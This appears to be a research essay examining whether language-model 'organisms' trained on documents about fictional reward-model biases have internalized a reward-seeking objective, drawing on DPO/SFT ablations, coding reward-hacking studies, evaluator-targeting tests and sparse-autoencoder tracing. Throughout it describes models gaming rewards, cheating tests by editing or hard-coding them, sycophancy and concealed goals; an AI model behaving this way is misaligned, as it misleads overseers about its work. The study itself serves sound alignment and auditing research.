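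Models began to choose the acacia after they had both read about Acaciawl and practised choosing the owl, but never after doing only one of the two. The team found the same pattern with two other characters and in both models they tested, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The unpractised behaviour appeared in 0 per cent of answers after reading alone, and in 23 to 93 per cent after reading and practice. Two other judge models gave consistent results when they rated the same answers.

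The effect of further training depended mostly on whether the trained behaviour matched the character in the documents. When the researchers took the Qwen model trained on documents about Acaciawl and trained it to prefer cats, it still never chose the acacia. When they trained it to prefer eagles, it chose the acacia 9 per cent of the time.

This result considerably weakens the reply. The organisms' creators treat the failure of training on documents alone as evidence against imitation, but Hahm and colleagues found the same failure in a case where nobody had told the models that anything would score well. Owls and acacias have no more in common than chocolate and variable names, but the documents attributed both to one character, and training on one was then enough to bring out the other.

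The experiment also shows that a model can link two behaviours that no document mentions together. In another version, one set of documents paired behaviour A with behaviour B, and a second set, about a different character, paired B with C. After practising only A, the Qwen model showed C in 64 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the characters. A model could therefore connect chocolate with variable names even if no document about reward models discussed both.

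*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories can also affect an assistant without any practice in chat. It trained models on stories in which certain types of human character had odd habits. In ordinary chats, the assistant adopted the habits of helpful characters but not dismissive ones, apparently because it resembled the helpful ones more. The language models in the organisms' documents should resemble an AI assistant even more closely, so it could plausibly imitate them.

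These experiments differ from the organisms in important ways. Hahm and colleagues didn't study reward-model biases, and their models were much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Their documents also made the connection unusually explicit. The instructions for writing them described a love of owls and acacias as a marker of Acaciawl, and added that anyone who doesn't favour owls has no favourite tree. The documents about reward models probably didn't claim that every AI with one bias, such as adding chocolate to recipes, also has another, such as misnaming variables. The link between the biases may therefore be weaker, although the organisms practised 46 or 47 behaviours and Hahm and colleagues' models practised only one.

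If the documents describe AI systems that exploit biases in order to score well, a model that imitates them might copy their motive as well as their behaviour. It would then respond to new beliefs about reward just as a model with the objective would, so by the definition used here it would have the objective. The held-out biases can't show whether the model has copied the motive or only the list of behaviours, because the documents contain both. A bias that the model first learns about in a prompt is a better test, provided the prompt doesn't also say that AI systems exploit it.

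In the earlier example with invented likelihoods, the held-out result favoured an objective over separate quirks by nine to one. The small number of biases and the doubts about the judge are reasons to lower that ratio, perhaps to 4.5 to one, which would still be strong evidence against wholly separate quirks. The result hardly favoured an objective over imitation, and the experiment with owls and acacias gives no reason to favour an objective more strongly.

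## What in the training makes the exploitation general?

Training the Llama organism to exploit some biases made it exploit other, held-out biases more, but only when the training used DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues took the model that had read the documents and trained two versions of it, one by DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and the other by SFT on the high-scoring answers alone. Both versions came to exploit the practised biases more. On the held-out biases, DPO raised exploitation substantially, while SFT lowered it below the level that reading alone had produced.

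Both versions were trained on the same documents and on the same answers exploiting the same biases. So training on answers that exploit many varied biases is not enough to make a model exploit others. Unless the two runs also differed in some incidental setting, the cause must be the low-scoring answers and how DPO uses them.

### Where the pairs came from

The team took prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and sampled six answers to each from the document-trained model. For four of the six, they told the model it was undergoing RLHF and that its goal was to maximize the reward model's score. They asked it to plan its answer in a section the reward model would supposedly never see. They wrote the start of the plan themselves, stating the goal of a maximal score and beginning to work out which biases from the fictional Oxford study to exploit. For the other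 two answers, the model got only the user's prompt.

The team then discarded the plans and kept the final answers. For each prompt, they labeled the two answers in which the classifier counted the most exploited biases as preferred, and the two with the fewest as dispreferred. Since the model exploited fewer biases without the instruction, most of the preferred answers probably came from the four samples generated with it.

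### A leaky filter

Sheshadri and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the difference between SFT and DPO, based on their suspicion that the filter for held-out biases was worse at spotting opportunities for exploitation than exploitation itself.

Filtering could leave a lopsided set of examples, as a case with invented numbers shows. Suppose that chocolate is a held-out bias and that 1,000 recipes reach the filter, 400 with chocolate and 600 without. The filter should remove all of them, because any recipe is an opportunity to add chocolate. Suppose the check for opportunities misses 20 per cent of recipes, and the check for chocolate itself independently misses 5 per cent of the recipes that contain it. A recipe with chocolate survives only if both checks miss it, so 4 survive. A recipe without chocolate survives whenever the check for opportunities misses it, so 120 survive. The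 share of recipes with chocolate falls from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent.

SFT on the examples left after filtering would teach the model to leave chocolate out. If the model had been adding chocolate to 10 per cent of recipes after reading the documents, SFT would pull that rate down towards 3 per cent. SFT wouldn't reduce the practised biases in this way, because the team didn't filter them out.

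DPO would treat the same recipes differently. Imagine that a user asks for a Peruvian dinner recipe and that the filter fails to discard this pair of answers:

| Feature | High-scoring answer | Low-scoring answer | Effect of SFT | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's population in brackets | Present | Absent | More likely | More likely |
| Film recommendation at the end | Present | Absent | More likely | More likely |
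| Chocolate in the recipe | Absent | Absent | Less likely | Little change |

To see why, suppose the three features are independent choices, and the model currently gives the population 30 per cent of the time, recommends a film 20 per cent of the time and leaves out chocolate 90 per cent of the time. The high-scoring combination then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.054, and the low-scoring one has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.504. SFT trains the model to raise the first probability, and never adding chocolate would raise it to 0.06. DPO trains the model to raise the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is about 0.107. Never adding chocolate would not change this ratio, because the 0.9 for leaving it out appears in both probabilities and cancels. In a real network the features share parameters, so the cancellation is only approximate.

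Independent evidence supports this account of DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold headings. The untrained model averaged 5.9 headings. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, and reversing the preference cut it to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average was 6.1, so the number they shared had almost no effect. A difference of one heading was enough to push the average far above any count in the training data. The experiment tested only one, easily counted feature, and it doesn't show whether leaked examples are what made SFT fail in the Llama organism.

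Cancellation also explains only why DPO did not reduce the use of chocolate, not why the held-out biases became more common. To explain the increase, Sheshadri and colleagues add that the low-scoring answers typically exploited no biases, so the contrast taught the model to exploit whichever biases apply. But this assumes the generality we were trying to explain. A model that learns separate quirks could learn from the Peruvian pair to add populations and films, and learn nothing about chocolate.

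The contrast might favour a general lesson partly because the biases change from pair to pair. One pair differs in a population figure and a film, another in variable names, another in decimal places. Across thousands of pairs, the consistent difference is that one answer does what reward models supposedly like and the other doesn't. SFT has to fit everything in the high-scoring answers, most of which is ordinary text about dinner or software, so this pattern is a smaller part of what the model learns. In the combined rule given earlier, leaked examples would lower the habit weight for chocolate under SFT, while the contrast under DPO would raise β or γ, the weights on beliefs about reward and about other AI systems.

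The team didn't test any of this. A simple test would be to repeat the SFT run after people have removed the leaked examples. If the leaks were responsible, exploitation of the held-out biases should no longer fall. If exploitation stayed flat instead of rising, the contrast with bad answers would still be needed to explain the generality. The Haiku organism is consistent with that, since its training also included reinforcement learning, which likewise favours better-scoring answers over worse ones.

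### Learning from answers written under instruction

Most of the preferred answers came from a model instructed to maximize its score, and training then taught the model to give those answers without the instruction. It could learn to do this in two ways. First, it could learn to act as if the instruction were always present. The document-trained model could already use what it had learned from the documents to exploit biases when told to, so training might only have needed to make this the default, which would give the model something close to a single objective. Second, it could learn the individual outputs, such as stating a population or mentioning a film, without using what it had learned about reward models.

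*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gives some reason to think that an instruction can affect a model's behaviour even after researchers remove it from the training data. The experiment used coding problems with one incorrect test, so a model could pass every test only by special-casing the faulty one. GPT-4o-mini cheated in this way 28 per cent of the time when a system prompt encouraged it to. The researchers discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model only on honest solutions. The model cheated more than it had before training when they left the system prompt out of the training data, but it cheated less when they kept the prompt in.

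If only the final answers mattered, training on honest ones should have reduced cheating in both cases. The model's written reasoning, which the researchers kept in the training data, probably passed on the tendency to cheat. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests and about a third included a stated intention to pass them, even though the solutions that followed were honest. Other OpenAI models also cheated more when trained on the data with the prompt removed than with it left in, so the effect wasn't limited to GPT-4o-mini.

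This gives some support to the objective reading, but it applies less clearly to the Llama organism, whose developers discarded the plans. The experiment lacks a comparison with training on the code alone, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. A comment on the post points out that training makes the target text more likely through whatever change to the model is easiest, which need not be the computation that originally produced the text. An answer written by a model that was thinking about reward can therefore teach another model only a habit. This concern applies more strongly to the Llama organism.

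Leaving the instruction in has the opposite effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model entirely on code that cheats by hard-coding the expected answer to a test. When each training prompt explicitly asked for code that works only on that test, the model later cheated less on prompts without the request and wrote more correct solutions. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. A natural interpretation is that the explicit request accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. The Llama organism's training removed the request, so all the training pressure fell on its default behaviour.

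Instructions in the training prompts may change only part of what a model learns by default. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on answers that praised the user and agreed with the user's arithmetic. Instructions to praise the user reduced how much praise the model learned to give, but mostly failed to stop it from learning to agree with wrong answers. The two behaviours always occurred together in training, and both look like attempts to please, yet the model seems to have learned them at least partly separately, as it would if they were quirks.

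The SFT version of the Llama organism is further evidence that removing the instruction doesn't by itself produce a general tendency. It was trained on the same high-scoring answers, most of them presumably written under the same instruction, and it became less likely to exploit the held-out biases. Leaked examples could have masked a general tendency, but only a fairly weak one. Researchers could test the instruction's role directly by producing the preferred answers without it, for instance by having a different model insert the biases one at a time into ordinary answers. If DPO on those answers raised exploitation of the held-out biases just as much, the instruction would not have been what made the exploitation general.

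### When coding tricks spread

Several groups have trained models on some ways of cheating and tested them on others. Most of this work concerns reward hacking in code, where a model passes the tests without solving the problem. It's a useful comparison because no planted documents link the tricks, although pretraining might already have linked them. Pretraining text contains many discussions of cheating, so the model probably has a concept that covers both deleting a test and hard-coding its answer. Ordinary text doesn't group the reward-model biases about chocolate and variable names in this way.

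In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. It fine-tuned four open models for ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to be informative. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used about 25 per cent, while Qwen 3 32B used less than 5 per cent.

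After training on thirteen varied tricks, the two models could find new exploits about equally well, but only GPT-OSS had acquired much of a tendency to use them unasked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look, so it seems to have taught them few new skills. Evaluators would have missed the difference between the models if they had always prompted them to cheat, and could mistake a lack of skill for a lack of inclination if they never did.

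The result also seems to conflict with the Llama ablation, since here SFT alone did generalize. The leaky filter could explain the conflict, because EleutherAI's training examples demonstrated exploits, while the Llama organism's may have included many answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. That would not explain why Qwen and GPT-OSS differed. EleutherAI says only that the difference may be related to how slowly Qwen models learned to cheat in its reinforcement-learning experiments.

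Training on a single trick can be enough to make exploitation general. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models number puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their solutions. They first trained the models by SFT on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 per cent of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles. When the team removed the cheating examples before SFT, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

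The team then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4 to 41 per cent for a version of the model specialized for code. The models cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code, whereas on the puzzles they had overridden the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit the reward.

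A drop in the ability to solve tasks honestly could account for some of this, because cheats make up a larger share of passing solutions when fewer honest ones pass. But it can't easily account for all of it. If 4 of every 100 passing solutions were cheats and the number of cheats stayed the same, honest solutions would have to fall from 96 to about 6 for the cheats' share to reach 41 per cent.

The same experiment provides good evidence of habit. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated on the puzzles, it almost always overrode the test, although changing the puzzle to an easier one would have earned the same reward. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning, without any examples, always cheated by changing the puzzle. A model can apparently stick to one way of cheating on familiar tasks and still be more inclined to cheat on new ones. The starting point also mattered,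 as with EleutherAI's models. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat on the puzzles when 1.2 per cent of its examples were cheats, although a smaller Llama reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent when cheats made up at least 5 per cent of its examples.

Exploitation can spread between coding and conversation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, and training it to be sycophantic raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. However, a detector trained on one of these behaviours was often little better than chance at recognizing the other, so the spread is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

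### Reasoning about reward

If a general tendency works through beliefs about reward, we would expect training to increase reasoning about reward. Experiments in 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than those in use now, provided an early sign of this. Researchers gave the model four kinds of multiple-choice task with flawed scoring, such as questions that awarded the point for agreeing with the user's opinion. Over 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each question, with reasoning, and was then trained on the highest-scoring one. Afterwards it exploited flaws in four other kinds of task 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged from one percentage point on a task about sorting email to 19 points on one about choosing between pieces of code.

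The model's reasoning also referred more often to how its answers would be evaluated. The researchers suggested that when several tasks have different flaws, training most strongly reinforces the reasoning that leads to high reward in all of them, and that this reasoning then carries over to new tasks. Training on separate exploits could then produce one general tendency. But in related experiments, even training on honest answers made the model exploit flaws more often in most settings, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

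Documents can produce such reasoning without demonstrations. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on one of two sets of documents, neither of which included examples of reward hacking. One set described a world in which Claude seeks to maximize reward and always exploits flaws in its tasks when it can, and the other described one in which it never does. In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the second lowered it to 3.5 per cent. A Haiku model showed the same pattern, but in one mid-sized model the first set produced no increase, for reasons the team couldn't identify.

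Both sets made the largest model reason about reward more often, from 0.5 per cent of responses to 7.3 per cent with the first set and 2.2 per cent with the second. With the second set, the model reasoned about reward more but hacked less. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra reasoning to documents in that set that describe following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward. We would expect this result if beliefs about what earns reward were steering the model. But the documents also describe Claude's behaviour directly, so we would expect the same changes in hacking if the model were imitating those descriptions.

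A further experiment combined documents with practice, as the organisms' training did. After reading the documents, the models went through ordinary supervised training, which left very little reasoning about reward, and then reinforcement learning that accepted both honest and hacking solutions. The reinforcement learning made all the models hack more, whatever they had read, but those that had read about a reward-maximizing Claude reasoned about reward much more often as they hacked.

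This may help resolve a conflict over the effect of variety in training. On the simplicity argument, a wide range of tricks should push a model towards a general tendency. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained models on many kinds of hackable coding task without documents and found partial generalization, which they interpret as a toolkit of strategies. They suggest that documents may lead a model to think of reward hacking as one trait. If so, variety would matter less than whether the model already has an idea that connects the tricks.

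Pretraining may supply that idea for cheating in code, at least in some models, but for chocolate and variable names it has to come from the documents. The documents support both the reading that the model learns the objective of pleasing the reward model and the reading that it imitates the AI systems they describe. DPO doesn't separate the two, because the preferred answer in every pair both would score well with the imagined reward model and resembles what those AI systems write.

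## Does the model favour the reward model over other evaluators?

The held-out biases can't distinguish an objective from imitation. A preference that first appears in the prompt can help, because the model has never been trained to act on it and no document has linked it to AI systems.

A model that follows the new preference, however, may just be compliant. Developers train chatbots to accommodate people's wishes, so a model told that someone likes bullet points may use them regardless of who that is. Experimenters can check this by attributing the same preference to a reward model in some prompts and to another evaluator, such as a mathematician, in others. A generally compliant model should follow both about equally often, while a model with an objective about reward models should follow the reward model more often.

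### Measuring the difference

The measure is a difference between two rates:

D = P(follows the preference | attributed to a reward model) − P(follows the preference | attributed to another evaluator)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experimenters test a preference for bullet points before and after a model's training.

| | Attributed to a reward model | Attributed to a mathematician | D |
|---|---|---|---|
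| Before training | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| After training | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Training raised the rate for reward models (first column) by 20 points, but only the 13-point increase in D is specific to reward models. The rate for the mathematician also rose, by 7 points, so some of the change is general compliance or a greater tendency to use bullet points.

The "before" row matters because an untrained model may already treat evaluators differently. It might reasonably give more weight to what readers of an answer like than to what a reward model likes, so D would start below zero. In that case, a trained model with a D of zero could have moved a long way towards the reward model.

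D also shrinks when the model follows nearly every preference anyway. Suppose that, in the rule used earlier, belief about reward adds 1 to the number that σ converts into a probability. If the model would follow another evaluator half the time, attributing the preference to a reward model raises the rate from 50 to 73 per cent, so D is 23 points. If it would follow the other evaluator 98.2 per cent of the time, the same addition raises the rate to only 99.3 per cent, and D is about one point. The difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is 1 in both cases, which is why Højmark and colleagues report a similar gap in log-odds.

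### A preference hidden in the news

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a test of this kind that both organisms took. The model reads several news articles, one of which reports that a reward model prefers a feature such as bullet points or certain words. It then answers a question about a different article. In the control version, the preference belongs to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The experimenters measure how often the answer shows the preferred feature in each version.

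Nobody asks the model to act on the preference, and the question gives it no reason to mention it, so obedience is a less likely explanation than it would be if the prompt opened with a request for bullet points. But the test is also harder, because the model has to notice a detail in an article it wasn't asked about and realize that the detail could affect the score of its own answer.

In the Haiku organism, the difference between reward models and other evaluators grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama organism, Sheshadri and colleagues saw only a small increase, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

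The Haiku result is better evidence for an objective than the held-out biases are. The model had only just encountered the preference, so it can't have already had a habit of satisfying it, nor can it have copied the behaviour from documents that never mentioned it. It might be imitating AI systems that generally do what reward models score highly, but then it would have the objective by the definition used earlier.

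Eleven points is still a modest effect. If the difference was near zero before training, attributing the preference to a reward model changed the Haiku organism's behaviour in only about one answer in nine. The result supports the general tendency Anthropic describes, but it seems too strong to say that the model does "whatever" it believes reward models rate highly if it usually behaves the same way when the preference belongs to a mathematician. The difficulty of the task may partly explain the small effect, since a model that overlooks the relevant article has no new belief to act on.

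The 11 points also make the Llama result more informative, because they show that the test can detect a difference in at least one model. However, the two organisms differ in their starting model, in whether their documents carried a tag and in how they practised exploiting the biases. Any of these differences could explain why the Llama organism did worse.

### An independent test of the Llama organism

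James Hoffend tried a more direct version on the Llama organism in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. Each prompt began with a preference attributed to "our reward models", peer reviewers or readers, followed by a question about photosynthesis, the causes of climate change or how to make bread.

Hoffend used five preferences that were not in the organism's training:

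- historical figures from before 1900
- bullet points
- specific statistics
- rhetorical questions
- hedging words such as "perhaps"

With 50 answers for every combination of preference, evaluator and question, the experiment produced 2,250 answers.

| Preference attributed to | Answers with the preferred feature | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 600 of 750 | 80.0% |
| Peer reviewers | 600 of 750 | 80.0% |
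| General readers | 588 of 750 | 78.4% |

Averaging the two other evaluators gives a D of 0.8 points, and Hoffend found no significant difference between any pair. For the comparisons with readers, the counts give a p-value of about 0.48 rather than the reported 0.57, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Hoffend estimates that the experiment would probably have detected a difference of four or five points. That is slightly optimistic, because a true difference of four points would reach significance only about half the time. The difference would have to be nearly six points to meet the usual standard of an 80 per cent chance of detection.

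On these figures, reward models look unlikely to have an advantage as large as 11 points. The bigger problem is that the figures come from a short program that looked for simple signs of each feature, and Hoffend acknowledges that these detectors are coarse. The published code counts an answer as using bullet points if it has more than three line breaks, which most answers with a few paragraphs would have. It counts an answer as mentioning a historical figure if it contains "16", "17" or "18", so a recipe that calls for an oven at 180°C would count.

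Hoffend didn't include prompts without a stated preference, so we don't know how many of the 80 per cent would have shown the feature anyway. It is also suspicious that two evaluators both had totals of exactly 600. This would happen if the detectors fired on all 150 answers for four of the preferences and on none for the fifth. Hoffend doesn't give rates for each preference, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the attribution could hardly have made a difference.

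The published code also gives the model the prompts as plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, even though the model was trained to exploit biases in chat. The phrase "our reward models" suggests that the developer is speaking, so even a positive D might have reflected deference to the developer. Hoffend also doesn't say which stage of training the tested model came from or report a comparison with the original Llama.

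Hoffend, a student working independently, says that the experiment tests whether the model follows stated preferences, and that the model could still represent reward models specially in ways the experiment didn't capture. No other group appears to have repeated it. Its result agrees with the weak result from the news articles but adds little evidence. A rerun with a no-preference condition and a language model as judge would take little effort and be much more informative.

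### Why the Llama organism might show so little

Sheshadri and colleagues say their tests on unfamiliar biases show that the model has "internalized" an objective, which is why they call the model analogous to AIs with misaligned goals. Whether the news-article result undermines that claim depends on why the increase was so small.

The Llama organism may never have acquired the objective. It would then have exploited the held-out biases either because practised habits spilled over or because it imitated the AI systems in its documents. Imitation fits the combination of results well, because the documents linked the held-out biases to AI systems but could not have linked a preference invented for the test to them. It also fits Shenoy and colleagues' failure to get the model to mention reward using an introspection adapter, although they attribute that failure to the adapter. If this explanation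 is right, the claim that the model internalized the objective is wrong. Auditors who use the model to practise finding a hidden goal would be looking for something that isn't there, although its odd behaviours and concealment are real.

Alternatively, the model may have acquired the objective only for biases it learned from documents. Its DPO prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, which presumably contained no news about reward models. DPO could therefore have strengthened its use of knowledge from the documents without teaching it to act on new information in a prompt. The model may even have learned to exploit only the biases in the fictional Oxford study, rather than whatever a reward model scores highly, because most of the preferred answers probably came from plans that began with that study.

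In that case, "internalized" would fairly describe how the model treats its 52 biases, but a developer wouldn't need to worry that a remark in a conversation would set off a new behaviour. Further training on documents still might. Researchers could test this by training the model on documents that describe a fifty-third bias, but no AI system exploiting it, and seeing whether the model exploits the bias without practice.

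The model could also have a fully general objective but fail to see that the prompt is relevant to it. An article about reward models doesn't necessarily imply that one of them will score the model's answer. Hoffend's prompts made the connection much clearer by referring to reward models "that evaluate responses". If a version of that experiment with better scoring still found no preference for reward models, a failure to make the connection would be a much less plausible explanation.

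More capable models sometimes have the opposite problem and recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which a model noticed that the prompt set graders against users. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It was seeking reward, but this test would have counted its answer as evidence that it wasn't. In another example, an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for an odd number and shown data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, and it chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. The Llama organism is an older and weaker model, and it seems more likely to have missed the connection than to have recognized the test. Either way, the test would have underestimated an objective that the model has.

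Even a model that does make the connection may treat all the evaluators alike. Reward models imitate human ratings, so learning that reviewers like bullet points is some reason to think that reward models like them too. A model devoted to reward models might then follow the preferences of both. Højmark and colleagues saw this belief transfer in their early experiments. It was strong enough to make models trained to please one authority respond about equally to documents about any of the authorities, so the comparison failed to reveal each model's known objective. Belief transfer is a serious objection to D as a measure, although the Haiku organism's 11 points suggest that it need not erase the difference completely.

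A better prompt would give the evaluators conflicting preferences. One version could say that a reward model prefers bullet points and readers prefer paragraphs, and a second could swap these preferences. The model could no longer satisfy both evaluators, and comparing the two versions would cancel out any general tendency to use bullet points. Hoffend also suggests testing conflicting preferences, but nobody seems to have reported doing this with either organism.

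Finally, the news-article test may have been too small to measure the increase reliably. Two 95 per cent confidence intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between them is significant, so overlap doesn't establish that there was no change. If the model follows preferences about half the time, an experimenter needs roughly 320 independent answers for each kind of evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 11-point difference, and about 1,600 to detect a 5-point difference. Repeated answers about the same few preferences provide less information than independent ones, because a model may favour bullet points and avoid rhetorical questions for reasons unrelated to who prefers them. If the test was too small, it neither supports nor refutes the claim of internalization, and the evidence for that claim has to come from the five held-out biases.

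The available results can't settle which explanation is right, but they should lower confidence in the claim somewhat. Suppose the weak news-article result had a probability of 0.6 if the Llama organism has the objective, 0.85 if it is imitating AI systems and 0.9 if it has separate quirks. These numbers are invented, and the first is fairly high because a model with the objective could still fail the test for other reasons. The odds of an objective over quirks would then fall from the earlier estimate of 4.5 to 3, and the odds of an objective over imitation from 1.125 to about 0.8, which makes imitation slightly more likely. For the Haiku organism, the same test shifts the odds towards an objective, so "internalized" is easier to defend for Haiku, which is closed, than for Llama, the open model that most outside researchers study.

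## Do the separate biases share one internal mechanism?

Asking the Llama organism about its motives is unlikely to reveal them. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the organism and the original Llama 22 yes/no questions, including whether they would exploit a new reward-model bias if told about one, and concluded that neither model reports on itself reliably. Examining a model's internal activity doesn't depend on self-reports. It also allows a fairly direct test of whether the biases are separate quirks, because if they are, disabling one should leave the others intact.

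### Activity and cause

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to anything recognizable, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to describe the whole list as a mixture of "features". From the activations h, the SAE computes a strength for every feature, f = max(0, Wh + b). It then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

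h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training determines W, b, c and the directions d. It penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once, so only a few features are active on any given word. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

A feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it. For example, cooking features will be active while a model writes an omelette recipe, whether or not the recipe includes chocolate. Researchers test whether a feature causes a behaviour by changing the feature's strength while the model writes. Adding (s − f₁)d₁ to the activations sets the first feature to strength s and leaves the others unchanged. If turning a feature down removes the chocolate, that feature was helping to produce it.

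Even then, the label may not explain why the feature matters. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. One feature involved responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law was largely irrelevant to the answer, and the feature presumably helped because it also represents Texas. Similarly, a feature labelled "reward-model biases" might cause a behaviour because it represents what raises the score, or only because it represents what a certain set of documents described.

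### Inside the Haiku organism

The team that did best in Anthropic's auditing exercise used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). After 90 minutes of work by one researcher, the team found the documents about reward models by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the active SAE features. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the team's success is weak evidence about the model's motives.

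A second test, using a chocolate omelette recipe, was more informative. Searching the training data for similar text turns up only other recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, features about reward-model biases are active alongside the features about cooking. Anthropic's researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and showed that these features help cause the model to add chocolate.

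Anthropic's summary gives no rates for this, but Lindsey and colleagues examined the same organism in more detail. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the computations of the model's layers, which lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. They trained the transcoder on ordinary text and the documents about reward models, but not on chats.

One of the resulting features represents the reward-model biases from the fictional Oxford study. It is active almost exclusively where the study or its biases come up in ordinary text and documents, but it is active all the time in chats. Lindsey and colleagues formatted 100 short questions and statements as user messages to an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the chat format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. They linked five more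 features to the biases, although the passages that activate these are harder to interpret. Those five were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the chats and in at most 3 per cent of the unformatted prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced the path to some biased answers. In one chat, a user asks for top law schools, and the organism lists five and adds a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. It had read that reward models like this advice in legal contexts but had never practised giving it. The path runs roughly as follows:

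1. The chat layout activates features for human–assistant dialogue and for AI.
2. Those features activate the reward-model-bias features.
3. Separately, the list of schools activates features about law.
4. The reward-model-bias and law features together activate features that promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", along with others about reporting emergencies and about voting.
5. The organism starts a new paragraph with a reminder.

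The reminder is sometimes about voting instead, a bias the organism did train on. Suppressing the reward-model-bias features greatly reduced both kinds of reminder. It also greatly reduced a habit the organism had not trained on, following a poem with a rhyme about having written it.

| Prompt | Biased continuation | Practised? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | A rhyme about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
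| Top law schools | Call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Remember to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

Each law-school figure comes from 50 samples, so the true rate behind the last zero could be as high as about 6 per cent.

The reward-model representation therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the particular bias. The main feature is active whatever the user asks, and features about the topic, such as poetry or law, determine which bias the organism exploits. This is better evidence against wholly separate quirks than the behavioural tests. Suppressing features that also support an unpractised rhyme about poetry eliminated the voting reminder, which shouldn't have happened if the reminder were a self-contained habit.

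However, all three continuations in the table are afterthoughts, and in both chats the path runs through features for adding something to a finished answer. Suppression may have removed a general tendency to add things, which is spillover that the quirks reading allows. Repeating the experiment on a bias toward omission, such as omitting advice to see a doctor, would test this possibility.

The suppression may also have been quite drastic, because Lindsey and colleagues usually set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, which pushes the model further than switching the feature off. It would help to know how much the same treatment changed the organism's ordinary answers.

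Another concern is that the transcoder was never trained on chats, so it had to represent them with features learned from other text. Documents about reward models often discuss AI assistants, so the "reward-model-bias" feature might partly be the transcoder's closest match for "an AI assistant is talking". However, the transcoder also had features for human–assistant dialogue and for AI, which were more obvious matches. Lindsey and colleagues think the practice stage probably created the link between chats and the biases. They could check this by applying the transcoder to the version of the organism trained only on the documents. If the feature were already active in every chat, practice would not explain the link.

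Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are cases where it worked. These examples show that a shared mechanism operates in at least some of the organism's answers, but not how many of the 52 biases it covers.

### Two routes to chocolate

The evidence from the chocolate example is more mixed. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the organism answers "Chocolate". The reward-model-bias features push only weakly towards this answer. Features for ingredients such as herbs and aromatics, which are unrelated to chocolate in most models, push towards it more strongly, without involving the reward-model-bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training the organism to exploit the biases strengthened the general mechanism and also created a "hardwired" habit of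 mentioning chocolate whenever food comes up.

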